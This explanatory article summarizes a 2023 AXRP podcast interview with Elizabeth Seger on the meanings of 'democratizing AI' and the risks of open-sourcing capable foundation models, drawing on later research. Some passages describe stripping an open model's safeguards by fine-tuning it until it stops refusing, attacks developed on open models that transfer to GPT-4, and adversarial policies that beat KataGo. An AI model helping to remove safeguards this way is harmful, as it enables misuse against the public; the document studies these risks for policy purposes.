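# Elizabeth Seger on AXRP (2023): open-sourcing highly capable AI models and the meanings of "democratizing AI"

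## What is the interview about, and what prompted it?

AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is a series of long interviews about existential risk from AI ("x-risk"), the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently cripples humanity's future. Its host, Daniel Filan, mostly talks with technical researchers in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Episode 26, released on November 26, 2023, is about policy instead. Filan and his guest Elizabeth Seger, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, discuss what people mean by "democratizing AI" and whether developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to download.

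The conversation took place about a month earlier. Seger says in the transcript that the UK's AI summit "is happening next week", which puts the recording in late October 2023.

Seger told Filan that she began in bioethics, moved on to AI in healthcare, and ended up in AI governance by way of "a very long PhD program". She finished that doctorate, in philosophy of science at Cambridge, in 2022. At GovAI she led research on AI democratization, the sharing of AI models, and how AI affects a society's supply of reliable information, according to Battle of Ideas' *Dr Elizabeth Seger*, a 2023 speaker biography.

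By March 2024, when she discussed the same subjects on a Carnegie Council podcast, she had moved to Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, to direct its digital policy work. Demos published her report on reliable information in emergencies, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), in January 2026. She is now a senior policy advisor at the Tony Blair Institute, another think tank, whose staff page *Elizabeth Seger* lists open-source policy among her subjects.

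### The paper and the report

The interview follows two works that Seger led. The shorter one, *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), separates four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of its profits, and wider influence over decisions about it. It appeared at AIES 2023, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. Seger conceived most of the ideas and drafted most of the text. Aviv Ovadya wrote most of the material on methods of democratic governance, and Divya Siddarth, who co-runs the Collective Intelligence Project, shaped the part on profits. The other two authors are Ben Garfinkel of GovAI and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind.

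The longer work, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, came out in September 2023 and runs to about 60 pages. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Large language models such as GPT-4 are the best-known kind. The paper defines a foundation model as "highly capable" if it performs many cognitive tasks as well as a person or better. It argues that some highly capable models may soon be too dangerous to publish, and that other ways of sharing them can deliver much of what people want from publication.

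The report has 22 authors, though Seger recalled 25 or 26 in the interview. According to a note on its first page, authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim. When Filan brought this up, Seger replied, "That includes me." The report therefore doesn't reliably show what any one author believes, and the interview is useful partly because Seger identifies several of the opinions she gives there as hers alone.

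The paper grew out of Seger's frustration with people who said they had democratized a model by open-sourcing it, when it was unclear what that meant. She and her co-authors wrote the report because debate over whether to publish the most advanced models was quickly polarizing while governments were already trying to write policy. They wanted to counter this polarization by setting out both the risks and the benefits.

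### What a model consists of

Anyone who has the source code for ordinary software has the program, but people write only part of an AI model. They write the architecture, which lays out the model's structure, and the training code, which runs data through that structure and adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called model weights, until the outputs improve. After training, the inference code uses the weights to turn a new input into an output. A developer can publish or withhold each of these parts separately. The table below condenses a longer guide by Seger and colleagues.

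| Component | What it is | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Code for the model's layers and the connections between them | Learn how to train similar models; with the trained weights, run or fine-tune this one |
| Trained weights | The final numbers that determine how an input becomes an output | Nothing with the weights alone; with the architecture, run or fine-tune the model at very low computing cost |
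| Training code | Code that defines the architecture and adjusts the weights | Rebuild the model from scratch, given data and enough computing power |
| Inference code | Code that runs the finished model, often with safety filters included | Use the model, build it into products, and see how the developer tried to prevent misuse |
| Training data | The text, images or other material that the model learned from | Study what went into the model; with the code, train a new version |

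In the Carnegie Council interview, Seger compared the weights to an .mp3 file, which is a meaningless string of numbers until a player turns it into music. The player in this comparison is mainly the inference code. It is easy to replace, because competent programmers can write their own or have a chatbot write it, and it need not match the developer's version. Arguments about release are therefore nearly always about the weights. Someone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change or add abilities. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training.

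Few people can use the code without the weights, because they would have to train the model themselves. "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" put the computing cost of training a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) at $10 million to $100 million in 2023. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time. GPT-3, the strongest language model of mid-2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train, by one estimate cited in the report. By September 2022, an equally good model would in theory have cost $450,000.

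Seger made a further point to the Carnegie Council that I-want-it-all advocates of openness and their opponents both tend to miss.

Seger argued that most of the harm from open release requires only the weights, while many of the benefits also require the training code, the data and a record of how the developers made their choices. This contrast holds for researchers who want to know why a model turned out as it did. It is weaker for a small company that wants to adapt a model to its customers, since the weights and architecture provide most of what the company needs.

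### Why "open source" fits AI badly

The term "open source" comes from software, where it has had a formal definition since 1998. An open-source license must meet ten criteria, which include giving free access to the source code, allowing people to make and share modified versions, and not discriminating against any group of users or field of use.

Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, shows how far the usage has drifted. Meta called it open source, and anyone could download the weights. But the license did not grant commercial rights to companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and forbade using the model's outputs to train other large language models. These terms discriminate against a group and a use, so the license fails the software test. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, called Meta's marketing false and misleading.

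Even with a perfect license, it would be unclear what a model's "source code" is. It could be the training code, the inference code or both, and neither contains the weights. In 2023, experts disagreed about which components a developer had to share for a model to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative settled on its own definition in October 2024, but the disagreement continued. Anastasia Stasenko, who founded the AI company Pleias, says in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026) that no AI is open source in the way software is. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) uses "open-source AI" for any model with public weights, though many people now call such models "open-weight".

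Seger and colleagues also used the loose meaning, because they were interested in risk and a person planning serious harm will not care about breaching a license. They count a model as open source if at least its architecture and trained weights are available to everyone at no cost, whatever the license terms, so Llama 2 qualifies.

They also wanted to get away from a simple choice between open and closed, so they borrowed a scale from the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman. It starts with fully closed models, whose existence may be a secret outside the developer's own team. The next step is gradual or staged release, in which a developer puts out successively stronger versions and studies what people do with each. The scale then moves to hosted access, where people use the model through the developer's website, and API access, where their own software sends requests to the developer's servers.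 OpenAI offered GPT-4 through an API, as Anthropic did with Claude 2. Downloadable models come next, for which the developer publishes some components, usually including the weights. The scale ends with fully open models such as GPT-J, whose code, weights, data and documentation are all public. Downloads can be "gated", so that only approved people get the files. Most people use "open source" to mean the ungated downloads and the fully open models.

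Seger argued in 2024 that the debate presents two more false choices. One is between opening all models and opening none, when the dispute is mostly about frontier models. The other is between opening a model at the start and keeping it closed for good, when a developer can keep it closed at first, watch how people use it, and open it later. Legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) have since taken up the finer-grained approach by treating openness component by component, and they thank Seger among others for comments.

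### From Stable Diffusion to the EU AI Act

Seger traces the debate she and Filan discuss to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022. People could download it and run it on a consumer graphics card. The company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued that people everywhere should build AI for themselves because, for example, only the Vietnamese know what is best for Vietnam.

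People can use open models to undo a more cautious company's decision, as soon happened with Stable Diffusion. Google researchers described a technique for copying a visual style but withheld their code, citing the risk that malicious people would use images made with it to mislead. Seger and colleagues recount that eleven days later, one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, and then published it.

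Meta's first LLaMA model followed in February 2023. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Within about a week, someone leaked the weights, and anyone could get them by file sharing. The democratization paper calls the leak predictable. The open-sourcing report predicts frequent leaks, because the files are usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and people can pass them on without leaving a trace.

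In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and published the weights itself. Seger mistakenly places the leak after Llama 2 in the interview, but the report gives the correct order. The order matters because the two events bear on different questions. The leak is evidence about whether a developer can keep weights within a chosen group. Llama 2 was a deliberate decision by one of the largest technology companies not to restrict the weights this way, and in late September protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to object to its release of model weights.

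Legislators faced the same dispute. The EU had begun work on its AI Act with narrow, single-purpose systems in mind and was now extending it to foundation models. Some of those involved wanted to exempt developers of open-source models from its rules.

Seger found the argument polarized, with one camp unwilling to hear about dangers and the other unwilling to hear about benefits. She had attended workshops with people from both camps, including some who wanted to stop AI development altogether. She told Filan that every group had managed to agree that there may someday be a model too dangerous to publish. That agreement leaves open which model, how anyone would recognize it, and who would decide. People who accept an invitation to such a workshop are also probably more willing to compromise than those who don't.

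### AI governance on the eve of the summit

Toward the end, Filan asks how AI governance is going as a field. Seger says it is going well in that people are finally paying attention, which she credits largely to ChatGPT, but that it is stressful for the same reason. She names three big open questions.

One is compute governance, which her GovAI colleague Lennart Heim works on. It asks whether governments can use access to computing power to influence who builds large models. The approach is appealing because hardware is tangible, so people can control its flow. Another is model sharing, where she wants technical work on how to tell when a capability is too dangerous and on what people can do with each combination of components, so that rules do not block harmless releases along with harmful ones. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), there were still no commonly adopted standards for deciding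 when or how to release advanced models openly. Her last question is what international institutions AI needs.

Filan also asks how research differs when existential risk is the motive. Seger advises starting from the hypothesis that AI will have no effect on, say, political campaigns, and then looking hard for ways it could be wrong. Researchers who start with a catastrophe in mind tend to try to prove it, and many listeners stop paying attention when they hear the word "existential".

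Seger told Filan's technical audience that people who study governance, herself included, often know too little about the technology. She said she had relied on co-authors for the technical parts of the report. She urged alignment researchers to help fill this gap in knowledge, for instance at the AI task force that the UK government had just set up to test models.

She expected little from the summit ("It's two days"), but she hoped everyone there would recognize that AI could pose extreme risks, and that they would produce a plan for building international governance. The summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, went a long way toward the first goal. In a joint declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The summit did much less for the second goal.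 Governments agreed to meet again, which they did in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and they backed an international scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK turned its task force into a permanent AI Safety Institute. But the countries did not set up an international regulator or make binding rules about which models a developer may publish.

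## What does "democratizing AI" mean, and is it good?

In 2023, AI companies that talked about "democratizing AI" mostly meant that everyone should use their products. Seger told Filan that she wanted to push back against this usage. She and her co-authors asked what each of the four meanings in their paper was supposed to achieve and how.

Democratizing the use of AI means making it easier for many people to use. Seger and colleagues cite Microsoft, which promised to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all". The usual aim is to spread benefits, such as medical advice for people who live far from a doctor, or help with a formal complaint for people who struggle with the language. Developers also learn how people misuse a product when it is widely used. Companies can widen use by cutting prices, simplifying interfaces or helping customers fit a model into their work. Filan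 wondered whether letting people adapt AI to their own purposes was a separate meaning, but Seger counted it as part of use.

Democratizing development means helping more people design and build AI. Its supporters hope for faster progress, products that suit more kinds of people, and more outsiders checking models for flaws. The paper's best example is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world built it over about a year, with coordination from the AI company Hugging Face and money from the French government. Sharing models, whether by publishing them or in some other way, is one way to democratize development. Developers can also share computing power, teach programming, or offer tools that require no code.

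Democratization of profits means spreading the wealth that goes to companies building and controlling advanced AI. The goals include narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, supporting people who lose their jobs, and compensating those whose writing and art went into the training data. Governments could tax the profits and pay everyone a basic income, companies could give money away, or developers could license their training data. The paper quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who said it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the West Coast.

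Democratizing AI governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, including who may use it and which models a developer may release. It is meant to stop individual companies from making reckless choices for everyone, and to settle questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable. Legislatures and regulators can do some of this. Bodies that bring together companies, academics and campaigners can too, though their agreements are often non-binding.

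The paper also discusses two newer methods. In participatory processes, members of the public give their views, often through online platforms. Participants usually select themselves, so they can't claim to speak for everyone else. Representative deliberation tries to fix this by choosing participants by lottery so that they resemble the population. They then get access to experts and time to discuss. Meta, for example, quietly ran national and international pilots before scaling up.

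### Profits, benefits and the Windfall Clause

In an earlier blog post, *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratisation"?*, Seger called the third meaning democratization of "benefits". She told Filan that the word was too broad, because people also want wider use and wider development for the benefits they bring. The paper switched to "profits" to single out the argument about money accumulating in a few technology companies. Siddarth's Collective Intelligence Project kept "benefits" in its *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*.

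Filan used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant that cost about $100 a year, to show why the choice matters. If everyone in the world subscribed and did very useful things with it, the value of AI would be spread widely, but all the subscription money would go to GitHub. A programmer who earns an extra $1,000 a year thanks to Copilot keeps about $900 after paying for it, but she has no share in GitHub's profit. Seger agreed that "profits" was an odd category and that some of the paper's quotations, including Scott's, are really about value in general.

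The paper's most specific proposal for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and others, including two of Seger's co-authors, put forward in 2020. A company would sign voluntarily but could not back out. It would have to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a large fraction of the world's economic output, for instance 1%. A separate "Distributor" would spend the money on whatever improved human welfare most, such as infrastructure or grants to charities and governments.

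The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output was about $117 trillion in 2025, so the 1% threshold would have been about $1.17 trillion. Alphabet, the most profitable company building leading AI models, made a profit of about $132 billion that year, or 0.11% of world output. Its profit had grown by about a third since 2024. If that pace continued and world output grew by 5% a year, Alphabet would reach the threshold around 2035.

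At this level, the clause insures against one company becoming extraordinarily rich but would do little about less extreme concentration. Ten companies could each make profits equal to 0.9% of world output, 9% in total, without owing anything.

### How the meanings help and hinder each other

Filan asked whether progress on one kind of democratization leads to progress on the others. Seger replied, "I think kind of, maybe, sort of, not really." If more people develop AI products, more of them can profit, and the competition may prevent a monopoly.

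Filan's example was the release of ChatGPT, which let millions of people see for themselves what language models could do and form better opinions about what governments should do about AI. Seger agreed, and said that her parents had started texting her questions about it. But Filan also pointed out that once so many people had the product, it was too late to ban it.

The different kinds of democratization conflict most clearly when the public wants less access. If a citizens' assembly decides that a certain model is too dangerous for developers to publish, its decision democratizes governance but limits the democratization of development. Voters could also limit the sharing of profits by rejecting a tax on AI companies.

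In her blog post, Seger notes that Stability AI's chief executive defended publishing Stable Diffusion as a way to distribute control over AI, so that no "centralised, unelected entity" would hold it. She finds this ironic because the company made that decision for everyone on its own. She compares democratic rules on AI to speed limits and restrictions on medicines, because democracies often decide that people may not do whatever they like.

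### Where does the value come from?

Seger and her co-authors conclude the paper by arguing that wider use, wider development and wider sharing of profits are "not inherently good", but are good when they fit the interests and values of the people affected. Where a democratic decision would restrict access, they argue that democratization of governance "takes precedence over the others", because they think it gives the word "democratization" its moral and political value.

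Filan doubted the claim. He suggested that the word's appeal often has more to do with equality than with democratic decision-making, and that the two can conflict, since a majority can vote away a minority's rights. When he asked Seger to defend the claim, she stood by the part about access. But when it came to whether the value comes from democratic decisions, she said, "I don't know if that's exactly what we're going for in the paper." She added that there are many ways to serve people's interests, and that nobody needs a global panel to decide how to distribute water bottles. Filan later asked whether democratizing the governance of AI was inherently good. "I don't think so," she said, because the burdens of a full democratic process can outweigh its benefits.

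This partial retreat is probably wise. The paper conflates two standards: whether a decision serves people's interests, and whether they made it by a fair process. A competent regulator might serve people's interests without consulting anyone, and a fair referendum might leave most people worse off. In the interview Seger relies mainly on interests. Democracy is then a method to use when it works better than the alternatives, and she can no longer assume it takes precedence. She would need to show, for each kind of decision, that public involvement improves the result enough to be worthwhile.

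One could defend the paper's stronger claim by arguing that the process matters in itself. The paper hints at this when it says that the aim is legitimacy, meaning that people accept the process as fair even if they dislike the decision. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes this kind of reason, that it might be wrong to impose values on people even when the consequences are good, from the concern that rule by experts might have worse consequences.

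*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) develops this argument. It argues that people should have a say over systems that shape their lives because otherwise developers dominate them, even if the results are good. It also cites a 2019 experiment by Lee and others in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make participants think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of groups changed nothing. This suggests that people care about having a say, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may instead have learned, by experimenting, that the algorithm's division was the best available.

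### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

1. These calls rest on weak grounds, because AI does not itself create a need for democratic legitimacy.
2. More participation is redundant, because it overlaps with existing governance.
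3. Participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
4. It is morally short-sighted, and creates popular oversights and moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that prompt people to call for it.

Seger's paper cites Himmelreich, and Filan summarized his case for her. She accepts much of his objection about legitimacy. Himmelreich thinks people can demand democratic control over things that coerce them, affect their lives pervasively or organize large-scale cooperation. He argues that AI does none of these by itself, although institutions that use it may. In Filan's example, if police misuse facial recognition, it's the police who should answer to the public. Seger agreed, but she considers police use of AI a question of AI governance anyway, so her disagreement with Himmelreich is partly about words.

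Wielinga and Buijsman reply more directly that social networks and search engines affect people's lives so pervasively only because of their algorithms, so it makes little sense to treat the algorithm as incidental. They also point to software that governments use to detect fraud or profile job-seekers. In Dutch municipalities, civil servants have often introduced such systems without a policy decision by elected politicians.

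Seger also partly concedes the redundancy objection. She says many of the relevant rules already exist and need to be applied to AI. Filan mentioned Himmelreich's worry that several democratic bodies might issue conflicting decisions about the same thing, but Seger didn't address it. Wielinga and Buijsman answer the redundancy objection by arguing that laws leave a lot undecided. A law that requires watermarks on AI-generated text does not settle whether a company may replace its translators with AI. That's true, but legislatures also leave some choices to private companies on purpose, and a gap in the law doesn't show that the public wants another vote.

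Seger answered the objection about resources most fully. She granted that public participation can be very expensive and that the public often lacks the necessary knowledge. She would therefore reserve it for high-impact decisions that depend on values, such as how much risk to accept, and leave technical questions such as benchmarking to experts. Digital tools might also lower the cost.

Holding fewer consultations doesn't address the injustice that concerns Himmelreich, because it doesn't change who is able to attend. He argues that the most marginalized people lack the time, money and connections to take part, which taints the result. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern AI systems rather than design them, which would take less work.

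On injustice more broadly, Seger pointed to US Representative Anna Eshoo, who raised concerns about racial bias in Stable Diffusion's images, particularly those of Asian women, soon after the model's release. Seger believes Eshoo's statement influenced developers' later decisions, such as adding safety filters. But Eshoo was already an elected representative, and Himmelreich proposes making existing government institutions more democratic instead of broadening participation. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* takes a similar position, proposing indirect democratic oversight because direct participation might be too costly and burdensome.

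Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that Himmelreich's last objection depends on a narrow view of democracy as elections or adding up votes. Under majority rule, the groups that an algorithm treats worst can easily lose. Lin thinks a random sample of people who learn about an issue and discuss it together may do better, and cites studies in which deliberation helped people overcome individual biases. Such studies also partly answer the charge of moral short-sightedness, which neither Seger nor Wielinga and Buijsman address directly. They can't show that a well-informed panel will notice every important moral problem, but experts may miss some too.

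Seger's replies therefore leave the unequal burden of participation and the charge of moral short-sightedness largely unanswered. They also don't explain why her aims require more than better elected and administrative government. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend the project more broadly. They describe eight common skeptical arguments as "traps" that seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks and conclude only that people shouldn't dismiss it too early or for bad reasons.

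### Experiments with public input

Seger mentioned a new experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. In 2023 the two organizations asked approximately 1,000 American adults what principles an AI should follow. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

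The organizers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, and it emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and math tests, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories.

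This was more representative than an open online consultation, but it was not deliberation, since participants did not meet to question experts or discuss the trade-offs. Anthropic's staff also had to merge similar statements and rewrite them as principles that would work in training. The experiment had a small effect on the company's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with feedback from outside experts.

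Meta's exercises were closer to representative deliberation. Lin recounts that in late 2022 Meta began holding Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, first on virtual worlds and later on generative AI. The forum on generative AI, in October 2023, had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. These forums used deliberative polling, in which organizers survey a large group of people after they have learned about a topic and discussed it. Citizens' juries are smaller, meet for longer and tend to produce detailed recommendations. In 2019 Britain's National Institute for Health Research held two on whether an AI system should be accurate or explainable when it can't be both.

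OpenAI's 2023 Democratic Inputs program funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and found that the program rested on several shared but largely unspoken assumptions. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. In August 2025 OpenAI reported a survey of about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and changed some of its published rules in response.

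DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* calls the efforts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "promising, but constrained". In each case the company decided what to do with the answers. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that companies have selfish reasons to give up more control, because democratic processes could hurt them less than new regulation, a forced breakup or the loss of public trust. That may be right for controversial choices about how a chatbot should behave, but it seems less likely for a decision to delay a profitable model.

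### How people use the phrase now

In 2023, Seger was excited to see the governance meaning "seep in" among developers, but it has not displaced the older one. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a large study of papers on language processing and machine learning, found that researchers most often use the word to mean easier access, without engaging with theories of democratization. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) also criticizes using the word to mean broad access for businesses rather than control by communities. It argues that large AI systems can hardly be democratized, and compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful organizations can run. But the comparison rather supports Seger's distinction, because voters and legislatures can decide whether to allow nuclear power without running the reactors.

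Companies have also begun to use "democratic AI" to mean AI that comes from democratic countries or reflects their values, in contrast to AI from authoritarian rivals such as China. The paper does not list this geopolitical sense. OpenAI adopted this language in May 2025 for OpenAI for Countries, a program to help governments build data centers and adopt its products. The company said that democratic AI meant, among other things, free competition and preventing governments from using AI to amass control, but it said much less about giving the public a vote on what OpenAI does.

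In comments published by Publix, Annette Zimmermann says companies can't plausibly claim to be aligned with democratic values just because they operate in democracies, while keeping the real decisions about AI to themselves. A company can use the phrase in this sense without widening access, sharing profits or consulting anyone. OpenAI's first partner in the program was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies.

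## Why might some models be too dangerous to open-source?

Seger and colleagues think open-sourcing has done far more good than harm for most software and most AI so far. But they argue that for some highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future", the risks may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not open-source those models, "at least not initially". A model might become safe to open-source later, once society has better defenses.

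Seger and her co-authors define an extreme risk as a risk of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They worry most that people will use AI to help build biological or chemical weapons, or to attack infrastructure such as power grids. Seger told Filan she thought no AI in 2023 could do this, but that it would be wise to expect it in the "not too distant future". She and her co-authors were a little more definite in writing, advising developers to assume that the next generation of models could be this dangerous. They also cited an estimate by Anthropic that AI could be a real help to people misusing biology within two or three years (by 2025 or 2026).

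### Why flaws in models are harder to fix than bugs

Publishing software often makes it safer, because outsiders find bugs and help fix them. Whether this works for AI depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether publishing something helps people who would do harm more than it helps people who would prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out what decides this balance, and Seger and colleagues condense their answer into five factors.

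One factor is counterfactual possession, or whether attackers or defenders would get the knowledge anyway. Attackers often find software bugs by themselves, so announcing a bug may tell them little. But few attackers could train a leading AI model, so releasing its weights gives them something new. The defenders are often large technology companies that could have built something similar.

Publication also matters more when people can understand and use what they get. An attacker who reads about a bug may still have to write a program to exploit it, whereas a trained model is nearly ready to use. Meta spent 1.72 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) training the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights. At $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million. Running the model on a 750-word prompt costs only 0.2 to 6 cents. Even at 6 cents, $1.7 million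 would pay for 28 million prompts, and an attacker may need only a few to find one serious weakness in an important computer system. Companies also sell access to closed models by the prompt, so open models aren't necessarily cheaper to misuse. Having the weights mainly gives an attacker privacy and control.

Another factor is how many more people will work on defenses after publication. Open software attracts volunteers who can read the code and correct it. Open models attract researchers too, but the research is slow and takes a lot of talent and computing power.

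It also matters whether an effective solution exists. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that completely removes a software bug. Developers can rarely do this with a flaw in a large model, because nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to find the cause reliably. Some misuse doesn't depend on a technical flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which no one can patch.

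Finally, a solution has to reach everyone who needs it. A company that offers its model through an API can update it for all users at once, but people who have downloaded a model must choose to install the new version. Many people neglect even ordinary software updates, which usually improve the program. A safety update to a model often removes an ability that some users want to keep, such as making nude art, and attackers have no reason to install it. Seger thought this incentive to refuse updates was important but told Filan she didn't know whether people were actually refusing them.

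Once people have copied an open model's weights, the developer cannot take them back. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by running it without its filters or by fine-tuning it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have also used open models to develop attacks that worked on closed ones, including GPT-4.

Shevlane and Dafoe cautiously concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software bugs does. Their main reason was that social habits are hard to change. Seger and colleagues cite them for a somewhat different claim, that the balance between offense and defense shifts toward offense as models become more capable and complex, though Seger and colleagues also call this tentative.

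### KataGo

Filan suggested testing the argument on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. One of the researchers learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

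KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training, and the original attacker lost all 50 games in one test. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo searched many more moves ahead than in the earlier test.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to defend the program and failed in three ways:

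- More training on ring positions reduced the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but further training brought it back to 92%, for 8% of the computing power spent on the defense.
- Nine rounds of training KataGo and an attacker against each other produced a version that still lost 90% of its games to one new attacker. Another won 81% with less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
- A Go program with a different kind of neural network lost to ring attacks as well.

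Human beginners can easily learn to avoid the trap, so this is good evidence for Seger's view that flaws in AI can be easy to find and very hard to fix. It's weaker evidence for withholding weights, because the attackers never looked at KataGo's weights and only needed to query its network repeatedly for its preferred moves. Filan pointed out that having a local copy makes this much quicker, but putting a model behind an API won't prevent such attacks unless the company also limits how often people can use it. Seger called outsiders' ability to find flaws and report them to the developers a "huge benefit" of openness.

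KataGo also differs from the cases that worry her most. Wang and colleagues had to fool a program that was playing against them, but a criminal with an open language model can change the model itself, so making it harder to fool wouldn't help much.

### Too dangerous to build?

Filan asked on AXRP whether a model that is too dangerous for everyone to have would also be too dangerous for anyone to have. Seger accepted that there was an argument for this, and for hitting the "big old red stop button". But she thought a coordinated pause was unlikely, so governments needed a plan for what to do without one. She compared AI to nuclear weapons, which people probably shouldn't have developed but now have to deal with. More capable systems could also bring greater benefits, and it is easier to keep people safe if the most dangerous ones aren't widely available.

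This argument is about what is feasible, and it doesn't establish how many models are safe enough to build but too dangerous to publish, though there are probably some. If a model could help a murderer make a pathogen, the danger increases with the number of people who can use the model, and a careful company could keep that danger fairly low. But if the danger is that the company will lose control of the model, keeping the weights private offers much less protection.

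Seger personally worries about existential risk. She thinks cyberattacks, biological terrorism or AI that strengthens authoritarian governments could lead to it. She writes about less extreme catastrophes to persuade readers who don't accept the arguments about extinction, and because she thinks a catastrophe is reason enough not to publish a model.

Filan also asked whether open-sourcing AI would help defenders too. If one person used AI to design a pathogen, another might use it to design a treatment. Seger said she was wary of an arms race and that the aim should be to prevent misuse in the first place, but admitted, "I'm not doing a very good job answering this question." Filan suggested that people could also use AI for prevention, for example to look for new pathogens in wastewater. Seger liked the idea, but thought it would be simpler to catch misuse by keeping the models behind an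 API and monitoring their use. They agreed that more AI was a poor defense against AI that nobody could control.

Seger was also skeptical of racing to build powerful AI so that it can cure cancer or solve climate change. She would rather spend the billions directly on those problems, though she said this was her own view and that she was "riffing".

Seger's answer about defenders is too general, because the balance between attack and defense differs between fields. A company that uses AI to find bugs in its own software can fix them before anyone attacks, but a hospital can't do the same with a new virus. Shevlane and Dafoe note that there is still no vaccine for HIV.

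### How much risk does openness add?

Most of the report's critics accept that people can misuse open models. They want to know the marginal risk, which is how much open release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief published 17 days after the episode, called this "the critical question" and found the evidence "quite limited".

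Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a six-step test. It asks researchers to:

1. identify the threat and who would carry it out;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defenses;
4. give evidence of what open models add;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the added risk;
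6. state their uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the test to seven earlier studies and judged six incomplete. One was the report by Seger and colleagues, which they graded on its analysis of cyberattacks. They said it did not discuss how common malware attacks already were, gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any, and did not compare open models with closed models or the internet. They stressed that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. They also found that open image generators had clearly worsened one harm, the creation of sexual images of people without their consent.

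A pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, made a similar complaint in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) after checking the report's citations on biological weapons. Most of them ultimately relied on one exercise in which students questioned chatbots about pandemics. The exercise had no control group using only the internet, so it couldn't show what the chatbots added. The best evidence was Anthropic's statement about its own tests, but outsiders couldn't see the data.

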